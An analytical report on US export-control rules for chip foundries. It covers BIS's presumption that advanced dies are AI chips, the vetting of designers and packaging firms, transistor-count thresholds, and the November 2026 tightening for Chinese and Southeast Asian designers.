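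As the rule stood in 2025, a foundry could work through an order in five steps:

1. Check the process. If the die is not logic, or if it uses an older process with planar transistors, the presumption does not apply.
2. Check the designer. The presumption falls if an approved or authorized designer states in a data sheet or similar document that the chip's TPP and performance density are outside 3A090.a.
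3. If the foundry packages the die itself, outside Macau and the Country Group D:5 countries, it can overcome the presumption by attesting that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
4. If an approved packaging firm does the work, that firm can give the same attestation.
5. If none of this is possible, treat the die as a 3A090.a chip for data centres.

BIS also set higher transistor limits for packages without HBM, but the first of them was to start only in 2027.

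A chip that actually exceeds the thresholds remains a 3A090.a chip even if its data sheet shows lower figures and the presumption has been overcome. BIS expects foundries to keep checking the designers they rely on.

The note almost certainly contains a drafting error. Its last paragraph restates the default for large packages but refers to packages with "below" 30 billion transistors, whereas BIS's explanation of the rule uses "exceeding". Read literally, the paragraph would apply the default to small chips and contradict the two packaging conditions before it. BIS reprinted the whole note in its February 2025 correction without changing the word.

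### Three invented orders

The first order comes from a start-up in California. It has designed an AI processor with HBM and a TPP of 8,000, and it has agreed to the disclosures that make it an authorized designer. An accurate data sheet cannot overcome the presumption, because the chip does belong under 3A090.a. The start-up's status instead gives it access to a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing. TSMC can use the exception to send the dies to a private packaging firm in Malaysia, for example, provided the firm has no parent in a D:5 country or Macau. If TSMC packages the chips in Taiwan and ships them to California, it needs no export licence, because the requirement covers only destinations outside the United States. If the start-up had designed a small chip with a TPP of 1,000, its data sheet would have been enough to overcome the presumption.

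The second order is a phone processor from a company in Shanghai. The die measures 110 square millimetres, and the process fits 200 million transistors into each square millimetre, so the die has at most 22 billion transistors. The company cannot use its own data sheet to rebut the presumption, because a company headquartered in China cannot be an approved or authorized designer. But if TSMC packages the die in Taiwan, TSMC can attest to the transistor count and ship the finished processors to China without an AI chip licence. If the company instead asks for bare wafers so that a Chinese firm can package the chips more cheaply, nobody whom BIS trusts would see the finished package, and the presumption would still apply even though the chip is an ordinary phone processor.

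The third order is for a 600-square-millimetre die on a 7-nanometre process. The customer, a company registered in Singapore eight months ago, describes the die as a network switch. BIS has not approved the company, and Singapore is not among the places whose designers qualify as authorized. At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, the quick estimate is 54 billion transistors. A closer count from the layout might lower that to about 40 billion, which is still too high for a packaging attestation. TSMC therefore has to treat the die as an AI chip, even if it is a network switch.

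The Singapore order shows most clearly what BIS changed. Red flag 19 applied only to customers with headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, so this order would not have raised it. BIS had reason to worry about customers in Singapore. Two of the 16 entries it added to the Entity List that January, alongside the new rule, were for Singapore.

The presumption would also have held for the die that Sophgo ordered. Sophgo is headquartered in China, so its data sheet could not have rebutted it, and the die has more than 30 billion transistors even on the lower estimate. TSMC would therefore have needed a licence whether or not it suspected anyone of lying.

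### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the US chip industry's trade group, sent BIS comments on the rule in March 2025. The association wants lighter controls in general, but most of its objections concern specific, harmless shipments that the presumption delays.

The association's broadest request was to exempt all chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, on the grounds that they are far below the worrying range and unlikely to train AI models. BIS's concern about packaging is a good objection, because five dies with 9 billion transistors each could be combined into a package of 45 billion after each had left the foundry unchecked. The association seems to have expected this objection, because it offered to limit the exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent capability, such as a connection to other dies. That version is much safer, but the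 foundry would have to look for those connections in the layout, and BIS chose simpler tests partly because design files are hard to rely on.

The association also asked BIS to exempt multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. Each design usually yields a few hundred dies per batch. If BIS insisted on a limit, the association suggested 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer in each shared run. That is very little compared with the more than 2 million dies that TSMC made to Sophgo's order, but the proposal had no yearly limit, so a customer who booked a hundred runs could collect 60,000 dies. Booking that many runs would be a slow and conspicuous way to supply a data centre, and a cap on the total would remove most of the remaining risk.

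The case for exempting a foundry's own test chips is even stronger. A foundry makes them to check its manufacturing process and may send them to an outside firm for packaging before getting them back. No customer is involved, so nobody could misdescribe the chip.

Another objection is that the packaging firm may have to attest before it has a finished package to examine. If the designer is neither approved nor authorized, the foundry needs the firm's attestation before it can ship the wafers there. The firm can then attest only to the planned design, using technical details that the foundry has to supply. The attestation therefore partly repeats the foundry's own information, although the packaging firm adds the number of dies that will go into each package, which the foundry may not know.

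The remaining requests were for clearer definitions:

- Layouts contain dummy transistors, which do no computing and are there to make the manufacturing steps come out evenly. The association wanted BIS to leave them out of the count.
- It asked BIS to treat the subsidiaries of approved companies as approved too.
- It wanted only companies that package chips to qualify for the packaging list, since a firm that merely tests them cannot confirm how many transistors a package contains.

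In the general part of its comments, the association warned that US controls were driving foreign customers to suppliers outside the United States. This objection is weaker against the foundry rule than against most export controls, because a customer who leaves TSMC for Samsung faces the same presumption there.

### The licence for a presumed die

A foundry that cannot overcome the presumption must meet every licence requirement for 3A090.a chips. In its February 2025 correction, BIS specified that presumed dies needed a licence for any destination from 31 January. Other 3A090.a chips remained under the existing requirement, which covered Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. For a few months, foundries therefore faced a wider licence requirement than companies selling finished AI chips.

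The main licence exceptions do not help an unvetted customer. BIS limited the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception, and a second one for shipments to close US partners, to 3A090.a chips from approved or authorized designers. The invented Singapore company could use neither exception, so TSMC would have to apply for a licence and wait for a decision.

BIS's decision then depends heavily on where the die is going and who owns the customer. It reviews most applications for D:5 countries and Macau under a presumption of denial, so it refuses unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. The same presumption applies to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in those places, wherever they operate. If the Singapore company had a Chinese parent, the application would almost certainly fail.

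The case-by-case review that BIS introduced in January 2026 for chips such as Nvidia's H200 does little to help foundries abroad. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits this review to exports from the United States and keeps the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries, even when the chip is below the new limits on computing performance and memory bandwidth.

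As a result, a die shipped from Taiwan can face a stricter licensing policy than a far more powerful chip exported from the United States. Suppose a Chinese designer orders a die with a TPP of 1,000 and wants TSMC to send the wafers to a packaging firm in China. The die is still presumed to be a data-centre chip, and the licence application faces a presumption of denial. An H200, with nearly 16 times the TPP, gets a case-by-case review if Nvidia exports it from the United States. If the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, the Chinese designer can more simply have TSMC or an approved packaging firm package it and attest to the transistor count. The strict policy therefore falls mainly on bare dies and on packages with 30 billion transistors or more.

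Routing the dies through the United States would not help the Chinese designer. The case-by-case review has several conditions that a custom order can hardly meet:

- The chip must have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the policy.
- Total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold to customers for use in the United States. A chip made for one Chinese company has no American sales, and half of zero is zero.
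- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States before export.
- The exporter must certify that production for China will not take foundry capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.

The easier review therefore applies to finished products that American companies already sell in the United States. TSMC may well have made those products, but Nvidia or AMD applies for the licence and must vouch for the buyer. The change did not help Chinese designers with their own AI chips.

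### The doubt over the worldwide licence requirement

The presumption classifies a die, but the licence requirement comes from section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) of the Export Administration Regulations. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published one day before the foundry rule, had made that requirement worldwide. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* gives 15 May 2025 as the compliance date for most of the AI Diffusion Rule, but foundries had to apply the worldwide requirement to presumed dies from the end of January.

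In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the new requirements of the AI Diffusion Rule. That left foundries unsure whether they still needed a licence to send a die presumed to be a data-centre chip to an unvetted company outside China.

There were good arguments on both sides. On the strict view, the licence requirement for presumed dies was part of the foundry rule, which BIS had never announced it would stop enforcing. BIS had also given the requirement a separate compliance date and confirmed that date in the February correction. On the lenient view, the worldwide requirement existed only because of the AI Diffusion Rule, so it lapsed in practice when BIS stopped enforcing that rule. A foundry would still have to presume that the Singapore company's die was an AI chip, but at that time AI chips could go to Singapore without a licence unless the customer had a parent in a D:5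 country or Macau.

BIS acted as if the strict view were right. In April 2026, BIS (2026) postponed a deadline in the presumption from 13 April to 31 December. After that deadline, authorized designers would have to apply for approved status. In explaining the change, BIS cited section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) alongside the presumption. It would have had little reason to move the deadline if it thought the rule had no effect.

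BIS's next statement, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, made matters less clear. It confirmed the older licence requirement for companies with headquarters or parents in D:5 countries or Macau, which the AI Diffusion Rule had moved into the same section as the worldwide requirement. For all other companies, BIS wrote that its non-enforcement policy covered the destination-based requirements in that section. The guidance made no exception for foundries. A foundry's lawyer could read this as support for the lenient view, though BIS was answering a different question and probably did not have foundries in mind.

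John Moolenaar asked BIS to settle the issue in a letter that the House Select Committee on China made public on 10 August 2026. He wrote that many companies in the industry already seemed to follow the strict view, but he worried that others would adopt the lenient one, or cite it in their defence if BIS later tried to punish them. He suggested that BIS either issue guidance confirming that the worldwide requirement still applied to foundries, or formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and create a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and packaging firms.

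Moolenaar cited TSMC's dies for Sophgo as an example of the risk. The example is imperfect because Sophgo is a Chinese company, so TSMC would have needed a licence for its order under either interpretation. The gap mattered for front companies outside China whose Chinese owners were unknown to the foundry.

BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. It removed the worldwide licence requirement but kept the presumption, which settles whether the presumption had ended with the rule. It also gave designers in certain countries fewer ways to overcome the presumption. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS restored the earlier licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and extended them to Singapore and four other countries. The hypothetical Singapore order therefore needs a licence again, this time because of its destination.

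The rule's effect is less certain for countries outside those groups. Neither BIS's summary of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's overview lists a worldwide requirement for foundries of the kind Moolenaar proposed. Without one, TSMC could ship a die to an unvetted company in the Philippines without a licence, even if it presumed the die was an AI chip, as long as the company had no parent in a D:5 country or Macau. TSMC would then be relying on company registers and the customer's word again.

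| Period | Presumed die for a company with a Chinese parent | Presumed die for an unvetted company in Singapore | Presumed die for an unvetted company in the Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January to May 2025 | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| May 2025 to 18 November 2026 | Licence needed, as BIS confirmed in May 2026 | Disputed | Disputed |
| From 19 November 2026 | Licence needed | Licence needed | Apparently no licence needed |

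The rescission also does not settle the status of dies that foundries shipped during the eighteen months of doubt. If BIS brought a case over one of them, the foundry could cite the May 2026 guidance in its defence, and BIS could cite its February 2025 correction. BIS is accepting comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027 and could still add a worldwide requirement for foundries.

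## Approved and authorized chip designers

A data sheet can overcome the presumption only if it comes from an approved or authorized designer. Several US government agencies vet approved designers before BIS adds them to its published list. Authorized designers are not on the list, but they are based in a suitable country and let the foundry report on them to BIS. BIS created authorized status as a stopgap. From 1 January 2027, a designer can hold it only for a limited time after applying to join the list.

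### Who is on the approved list

BIS put 33 designers on the list when it issued the foundry rule in January 2025. They include the main American sellers of AI chips, such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, and cloud companies that design processors for their own data centres, such as Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. Because the presumption covers all advanced logic, not only AI chips, the list also includes defence contractors such as Boeing and Raytheon, the carmaker Tesla, and Block, a payments company that designs bitcoin-mining chips.

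Seven of the 33 approved designers are headquartered outside the United States: MediaTek and Realtek in Taiwan, Sony and Mitsubishi in Japan, Infineon in Germany, NXP in the Netherlands and Nokia in Finland. Samsung is not on the list, although BIS approved it as a packaging firm. Nearly all the start-ups that design AI processors are also absent, with Cerebras the one clear exception.

No company from mainland China is on the list, and none can join. BIS will not consider a designer that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country because, it says, such companies could face "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" to foundries to get restricted chips. The rule therefore also excludes an honest Chinese designer of phone processors.

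Some entries are vague about which company they cover. Google designs AI processors, but the list names its parent, Alphabet. Mitsubishi Group consists of independent companies, so a foundry with an order from one of them cannot tell from the list whether BIS has approved that company. This helps explain why the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to extend approval to subsidiaries.

BIS adds designers to its list by amending its regulations. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), published in April, changed a date but added no designers.

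### How a company applies

An applicant emails BIS a request for an advisory opinion, the procedure that companies normally use to ask how a rule applies to them. BIS requires the request to include:

- every name under which the company does business, and all its physical addresses;
- its owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any ties to governments or armed forces;
- the advanced logic chips it expects to design, with their performance, classification and known end uses;
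- a description of how it will keep records.

Someone with authority to bind the company has to sign a certificate saying the company will follow the rules. The company also has to agree to on-site reviews by US officials.

The End-User Review Committee, which includes officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, decides which chip designers to approve. It also decides which organisations go on the Entity List. To approve designers, it follows the procedure for "validated end-users", an older BIS programme that clears trusted foreign buyers in advance.

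The committee looks at the company's record of complying with US export controls, what its chips have been used for, its relationships with other companies, its ability to prevent diversion, and how strict its home country's export controls are. It can ask for an inspection before deciding.

Rejected companies can apply again, and rejection does not create a new licence requirement or prevent BIS from granting them licences. Approved companies must promptly report any material change. If a listed designer gets a new controlling owner, for example, it must ask BIS to modify its listing, and the committee reviews the company again on the same criteria. BIS can also suspend or revoke a listing.

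### Who counts as authorized

A designer qualifies as authorized if it meets all of these conditions:

- Its headquarters are in Taiwan or in a country in Country Group A:1 or A:5.
- It is not located in Macau or a D:5 country, and its ultimate parent does not have its headquarters there.
- It has agreed to give the foundry certain information, which the foundry must pass on to BIS.

The two country groups consist mostly of US allies and partners, including Japan, South Korea and most of Europe. BIS argues that these governments have their own export controls or a strong interest in preventing diversion, so companies there are less likely to lie to a foundry. Israel has many chip designers but is in neither group, so an Israeli start-up must get onto the approved list before its data sheet can overcome the presumption.

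The parent test matters because a Chinese company can easily open an office in Taipei or Munich. But the test concerns the ultimate parent's headquarters, so it does not automatically exclude a German designer in which a Chinese fund holds a large minority stake. It also works only if the foundry knows who the ultimate parent is.

### The vetting form

BIS wrote a 21-question vetting form to help foundries check these designers. The designer supplies information for the form, and the foundry sends it to BIS. Some questions are for the foundry rather than the designer, such as whether the customer has refused to discuss end users or is paying more than the market price.

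BIS worded every question so that a "yes" is a warning sign. The foundry can explain next to each "yes" how it resolved the concern. If it cannot, the answer counts as a red flag, and the foundry has to investigate further before going ahead with the order.

The questions cover the company's website, telephone number and address, its owners and managers, and the order details. The foundry must also check the company's name and address against the Consolidated Screening List, which combines several US government lists of restricted parties.

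The table applies some of the questions to a newly registered shell company and to Sophgo. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not qualify as authorized, but its order is a useful test of the questions.

| Question on the form | New shell company | Sophgo in 2023 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it lack a website? | Quite possibly | No |
| Do public records contradict what it says about its business? | Quite possibly | No public sign of this |
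| Is its name on a US screening list? | Probably not | It was not on the Entity List |
| Do its senior managers or lead engineers overlap with a listed organisation? | Only if it names the real ones | Possibly, as a former Huawei executive reportedly joined its board |
| Does any company in its corporate hierarchy have its headquarters in China? | Yes, if it reveals its real owner | Yes |
| Is the quantity out of line with its size? | Yes, for a large order | Very probably |
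| Do third parties in other countries pay for the order? | Possibly | Not known |

The question about quantity would probably have been the most useful for Sophgo's order. The questions about its website and address would have revealed little, but a small designer would have had trouble explaining an order for millions of large dies. A foundry also knows an order's size without relying on the customer.

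A well-prepared front company could still pass. It could rent an office, build a website, hide its owner behind a nominee in Tokyo and keep its orders modest. BIS does not ask on the form who drew the design, who paid for its development or which companies will buy the finished chips. Knowing who paid could be revealing, because a small company needs a backer to develop a large chip.

### The foundry's quarterly reports

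The foundry sends BIS the completed form every quarter, along with the designer's name, address and contact person. It also lists the product names and model numbers of the restricted chips it sold to the designer, and how many it sold.

The reports could be very useful for spotting orders like Sophgo's. If a designer with 40 employees appears in TSMC's report with 500,000 large dies, BIS can ask who is buying them. BIS can also add up a designer's orders from TSMC and Samsung, which neither foundry could do alone. But BIS might not learn about a die until four months after it ships. A die that leaves the factory on 1 November belongs to the quarter ending on 31 January, and the report on that quarter is due about a month later.

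BIS also left a potentially serious gap in the wording of the reporting duty, which covers only chips that fall under 3A090.a or that the foundry must presume do. Suppose an authorized designer gives TSMC a data sheet that falsely lists a TPP of 1,000. The data sheet overcomes the presumption, so TSMC could argue that it need not report the chip. On that reading, BIS would receive quantities for the AI chips that designers declared honestly but not for those they misdescribed. The title of the reporting section refers to all advanced logic chips made for authorized designers, which suggests that BIS intended broader coverage. Making this explicit would be worthwhile.

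Foundries do not have to file these reports for approved designers. BIS kept the power to require them if an approved company causes concern.

### What the foundry may take on trust

Both approved and authorized designers must still give the foundry a data sheet or another statement of each chip's TPP and performance density, and the figures must put the chip outside 3A090.a. The foundry can then rely on those figures, which it would struggle to work out from the layout. It does not have to count transistors, and it can send the dies to a packaging firm that BIS has not vetted.

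Suppose Qualcomm, an approved designer, wants a Chinese firm to package an ordinary phone processor. TSMC can rely on Qualcomm's data sheet for the chip to ship bare dies to China without an AI chip licence. It could not do this for the hypothetical Shanghai company's phone processor.

BIS does not require anyone to test the chip before the foundry accepts the figures, although it does require laboratory tests for finished chips like Nvidia's H200 to go to China under the easier review. The difference is understandable, since a new design may have no working samples when the foundry takes the order. But samples exist before volume production, and BIS could ask for test results at that stage.

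The foundry still cannot ignore signs that a designer's declaration is wrong. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025), a law firm's summary of the rule, describes the new checks as supplementing the foundry's existing duties. If a designer declares a TPP of 1,000 for an 800-square-millimetre die with connections for HBM, the foundry should ask why the figure is so low, since Nvidia's A100 is about that size and has nearly five times that TPP.

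If the data sheet shows that the chip exceeds the thresholds, the designer's status still makes the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception available. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this exception in November 2026 when it removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

BIS's reliance on trusted designers also requires the foundry to know who designed the chip, which can be unclear when a design-services firm places the order.

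### The deadline and the 180 days

BIS originally set the deadline at 13 April 2026. Before that date, a designer that met the location tests and agreed to the disclosures was authorized without having to apply. On 7 April, BIS moved the deadline to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process the applications.

After the deadline, only designers that have applied for approved status can be authorized, and they lose authorized status 180 days after applying. A company that applies on 31 December 2026 would lose it on 29 June 2027 if BIS had not decided on the application. Its foundry could then no longer use the company's data sheets to overcome the presumption, even for harmless chips.

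Read literally, the rule puts companies that apply early at an odd disadvantage. A designer that applied on 1 June 2026 would reach the end of its 180 days on 28 November, though it would remain authorized under the old test until the deadline. On 1 January 2027 it would have no time left, while a competitor that applied on 31 December would have almost six months. Anyone who applied on or before 4 July would get no extra time. A summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff supports this reading, because it describes authorized designers as those that have applied "within the past 180 days".

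In the introduction to its April 2026 rule, BIS suggests a more generous reading. It says that applications must arrive by 31 December, "after which time" applicants may be considered authorized for 180 days, so even early applicants would keep their status until the end of June. But under the regulation itself, the 180 days run from the date of the application, and a cautious foundry would follow the regulation. The introduction could also suggest that nobody can apply after 31 December, but the regulation allows a start-up founded in 2027 to apply and get its own 180 days.

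BIS has also not explained whether a company keeps its temporary status if BIS rejects its application before the 180 days end. The regulation does not explicitly end the status early, and it is unclear whether a second application would start a new 180-day period. If it would, a rejected company could keep its status simply by reapplying. BIS could fix this with a one-sentence clarification.

BIS expected the extension to result in 75 more requests for advisory opinions and 20 more approved designers, bringing the total from the original 33 to 53. It estimated that the 75 requests would take 38 hours in total, or about half an hour each. That seems far too low for a request that has to describe a company's ownership, joint ventures and planned chips. If many designers wait until December, the committee could easily have a backlog when the first temporary statuses expire.

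### Established companies and start-ups

Start-ups could reasonably complain that this system favours established companies. BIS listed the first 33 designers in the same rule that created the application process, so they did not have to apply. One factor in its choice was a "longstanding history of advanced IC purchases", which a start-up cannot have, and BIS said it would apply the same factors to later applicants.

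The regulation is somewhat more favorable to newcomers. Its list of factors omits purchase history, and a company can apply with only "credible plans" to design chips. A start-up with well-known investors and an experienced team might therefore have a good chance of approval. But the committee does not have to approve it, and BIS has not said how much weight each factor carries.

The 180-day limit could be a bigger problem, because the presumption applies when the foundry ships the chips. A start-up usually orders a few prototypes, tests them for months and then places a larger order, which the foundry needs several more months to fill. The start-up could be authorized when it receives the prototypes but lose that status before the larger order is ready. A foundry that foresees this may hesitate to reserve capacity for the start-up.

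How much losing this status would hurt a designer depends on where its chips are going. If BIS's November 2026 rule did end the worldwide licence requirement for foundries, TSMC could package a German start-up's restricted AI chips in Taiwan and ship them to Germany without a licence, even after the start-up lost its status. But TSMC would need a licence to send the chips to a firm in Malaysia for packaging, because the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception would no longer cover them. The start-up's approved competitors could keep using that firm.

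Still, there is a strong case for vetting designers once instead of checking every order. Unlike a foundry, US agencies can compare what a company tells them with licence records and intelligence reports. BIS wrote that it wanted the government to do this vetting itself, "rather than relying solely on foundry due diligence". Vetting once also saves a lot of work, because Apple and Nvidia order advanced chips constantly, and individual licence reviews of their harmless products would take officials away from orders by unknown companies.

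The main weakness of a single check is that it can go out of date. A company might change hands or start working for a client it did not mention in its application, and BIS relies largely on the company to report such changes. Since foundries do not file quarterly reports on approved designers, BIS also receives less regular information about the companies that place the largest orders. A short annual report on these designers would be a modest burden and give BIS a chance to notice unusual changes.

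The case for vetting holds without a 180-day limit. BIS could let temporary status last until the committee decides, so that an honest start-up would not lose its place at the foundry because of a slow review. A front company might then benefit from the delay, which is probably the best argument for the limit. But BIS would receive quarterly reports on that company in the meantime and could send the foundry an "is informed" letter if something looked wrong.

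## Packaging firms, transistor counts and the November 2026 tightening

Until November 2026, a chip designer that BIS had not vetted could get an advanced chip without an export licence if certain companies packaged it. The packaging company worked out how many transistors the finished product contained, and its attestation was enough if the number was low. Chinese designers relied on this arrangement because BIS does not accept their data sheets. On 19 November 2026, BIS ended the arrangement for Chinese designers, and TSMC and Samsung halted some shipments to Chinese customers the same week.

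### The two packaging routes

In the first route, the foundry packages the die itself, at a site outside Macau and the Country Group D:5 countries. In the second, a packaging firm from a list kept by BIS does the work. Whoever packages the chip has to attest that it meets one of two conditions, which BIS set in January 2025:

- The package has an "aggregated approximated transistor count" below 30 billion.
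- The package contains no HBM, and its count is below 35 billion for shipments completed in 2027, or below 40 billion for shipments completed in 2029 or later.

The higher limits probably exist because ordinary chips gain transistors with every generation. MediaTek reported 29.1 billion transistors for its 2024 flagship phone processor. MediaTek is an approved designer and can use its own data sheet, but a similar chip from an unvetted company would have been close to the limit.

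BIS gave no figure for 2028. Under a literal reading of the rule, a package with 33 billion transistors and no HBM would pass in December 2027, fail throughout 2028 and pass again in January 2029. BIS presumably meant the 35 billion limit to last until the next limit took effect.

Another difference between the routes could matter more. As BIS explains them, the foundry route bars packaging in China, while the other route requires only that the packaging firm be on the list. Amkor, an American firm on the list, has a large plant in Shanghai. Its staff there could face some of the same pressure to give false information that led BIS to exclude Chinese companies from the list.

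### Why BIS put the check at packaging

A foundry that ships bare dies cannot be sure what product they will end up in, because someone else may put several of them in one package and add HBM, as happened with the dies TSMC made for Sophgo.

The packaging firm sees the dies and the memory together. According to BIS, a foundry that does its own packaging "will know definitively" whether the finished product exceeds the transistor limit and need not rely solely on the customer's information. Counting the transistors also doesn't require confidential design files, only the area of each die, the process used to make it and the number of dies in the package.

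But the packaging firm cannot control what happens after the package leaves its plant. A buyer can connect eight packages on a circuit board, each of them below the limit. Data travels more slowly between packages than between dies in the same package, which is one reason AI chip designers pay for advanced packaging. The slower speed is tolerable for many AI workloads, since data centres already spread large models over thousands of separate chips.

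### The approved packaging firms

BIS started the list with 24 companies. Nine are Taiwanese, including TSMC and ASE, the world's largest packaging firm. Five are American, including Amkor and Intel. Six are South Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, in the trade newspaper Electronic Times).

BIS drew up the list from firms that were already packaging or testing advanced logic chips and were headquartered outside Macau and the D:5 countries. It then vetted each one with the other US export control agencies. Other firms can apply through the same procedure that chip designers use. Approved packaging firms do not have to file regular reports, though BIS can require reports from a firm that causes concern.

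The headquarters condition excludes large parts of the industry. China's JCET, one of the world's biggest packaging firms, owns STATS ChipPAC, which has plants in Singapore and South Korea. Those plants cannot get onto the list because BIS also considers where the ultimate parent is headquartered.

The list also includes HT Micron in Brazil, KESM in Malaysia and Fabrinet, which manufactures mainly in Thailand. Since November 2026, BIS has treated all three countries as diversion risks. Two days before the new rule took effect, the list still had 24 approved firms. BIS apparently distrusts unknown designers in these countries more than the packaging firms it has already vetted there.

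### How to count the transistors

BIS uses a simple formula for each die:

Approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × die area

For a package with several dies, the company that packages them adds up their transistor counts. The total makes sense only if it is limited to logic dies. A 16-gigabyte stack of HBM has more than 130 billion memory cells, each with its own transistor, so if memory counted, every package with HBM would fail and the separate HBM condition would be pointless.

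WikiChip, a chip technology reference site, puts the density of TSMC's processes at about 28.9 million transistors per square millimetre for 16 nanometres, 91.2 million for 7 nanometres and 171.3 million for 5 nanometres. Dividing each transistor limit by a process's density gives the total die area at which a package fails that limit.

| TSMC process | 30 billion transistors | 35 billion transistors | 40 billion transistors |
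|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nanometres | 1,040 mm² | 1,210 mm² | 1,380 mm² |
| 7 nanometres | 329 mm² | 384 mm² | 439 mm² |
| 5 nanometres | 175 mm² | 204 mm² | 234 mm² |

The 5-nanometre figures are the least certain. Angstronomics, a chip-industry newsletter, calculated a density of about 138 million transistors per square millimetre for that process, which would raise the first limit from 175 to 217 square millimetres. BIS's definition does not specify which type of circuit to use for the density, and memory cells pack much more tightly than ordinary logic, so two honest foundries could reach different totals for similar dies. A foundry would use the higher density if it were worried about penalties, but would prefer the lower if it were worried about losing the customer.

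A single 16-nanometre die from TSMC can hardly fail the 30-billion-transistor test. Even at the lithography limit of about 858 square millimetres, it would have only 24.8 billion transistors by BIS's formula. A die of that size needs about 35 million transistors per square millimetre to reach 30 billion. Intel has given a figure of 37.5 million for its 14-nanometre process, so the largest possible die on that process would have about 32 billion transistors and fail.

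The other way for a single piece of 16-nanometre silicon to fail the transistor count is to join many exposures together. Cerebras did this with its first processor, which TSMC made on a 16-nanometre process. The processor covered 46,225 square millimetres, most of a wafer, and had 1.2 trillion transistors. Cerebras is an approved designer, so it does not need to pass the count.

Packages with several dies reach the limit much sooner. Two 16-nanometre dies of 520 square millimetres each have just over 30 billion transistors between them. Designers also often combine dies from different processes. Suppose a package has two 7-nanometre computing dies of 150 square millimetres each and a 16-nanometre input/output die of 200 square millimetres:

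- The computing dies have 2 × 150 × 91.2 million, or about 27.4 billion transistors.
- The input/output die has 200 × 28.9 million, or about 5.8 billion.
- The package has about 33.1 billion.

This package fails if it contains HBM, but without HBM it fails in 2026 and passes in 2027. The designer could also shrink the input/output die to 90 square millimetres, which would bring the total just below 30 billion transistors without changing the computing dies.

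### AI chips that fit under the limit

BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a package below the limit would be an advanced AI chip. The figures for real AI chips suggest this was too optimistic.

A 7-nanometre die with the same performance density as Nvidia's A100 falls under 3A090.a once it reaches about 265 square millimetres, but it fails the transistor test only at 329 square millimetres. TSMC could truthfully attest that a die between those two sizes had fewer than 30 billion transistors, even though it would be a restricted AI chip.

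The gap is much wider for newer designs. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a die area of 814 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of 19.4. At that density, a 5-nanometre die of 175 square millimetres would have a TPP of about 3,400, more than twice the 1,600 at which the density test begins. Even a die of 82 square millimetres, with about 14 billion transistors, would be restricted. A real die this small would probably perform somewhat worse, because some circuits take up the same space on a small chip as on a large one, but the die could be about twice as large before it reached 30 billion transistors.

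The first processor from Groq, an American chip company, uses an older 14-nanometre process, has 26.8 billion transistors and contains no HBM. Groq rated it at 750 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 6,000. That TPP alone would make it a 3A090.a chip, yet it is below the 30 billion transistor limit.

The packaging routes would therefore have stopped an order like Sophgo's, because its die was very large, but not an order from a designer willing to use more and smaller chips. A small chip above the performance thresholds remained restricted even if it passed the transistor test, but the foundry again had to work out the chip's performance or trust the customer to know that it was restricted.

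### How TSMC applied the routes in 2025

TSMC began enforcing the packaging condition as soon as BIS required it. The Chinese trade outlet ijiwei reported in February 2025 that TSMC had told customers in China it would hold back, from 31 January, products made at 16/14 nanometres and below unless an approved firm packaged them and TSMC received that firm's signed certification.

This applied even to customers whose single 16-nanometre die could not reach 30 billion transistors. TSMC had little choice, because a low transistor count did not help without an attestation from TSMC or an approved firm.

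For an honest Chinese designer, the main burden was probably moving its packaging from a local firm to one on the list. In return, it could keep using TSMC's advanced processes without applying for licences. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, introduced its own 3-nanometre processor in May 2025 and said it had 19 billion transistors, well within the limit. NIO, a Chinese carmaker, had announced a 5-nanometre driver-assistance chip with more than 50 billion transistors, too many for either route.

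A source told Reuters that certain Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre technology until November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Reuters could not verify the arrangements under which TSMC made the chips. The orders could have been legal, since an AI chip with a TPP below 1,600 is outside 3A090.a. The chips could also have fallen in the gap between the transistor limit and the performance thresholds.

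### What the November 2026 rule took away

BIS kept the presumption for everyone but left fewer ways to overcome it for designers in places that, according to its summary, "face a license requirement" for advanced AI chips. BIS wanted more oversight of certain countries' companies that use advanced chip factories in third countries.

According to 이, both packaging routes are now closed to a designer if it is located in any of the following places, or if its ultimate parent has its headquarters there:

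- Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China and Russia;
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

That leaves them only the data-sheet route, which no Chinese company can use.

| Where the designer and its parent are based | Can it use its own data sheet? | Can it use the packaging routes? |
|---|---|---|
| China | No | No, since 19 November 2026 |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | Only if approved | No, since 19 November 2026 |
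| Taiwan, Japan or Germany | If approved or authorized | Yes |
| The Philippines | Only if approved | Yes |

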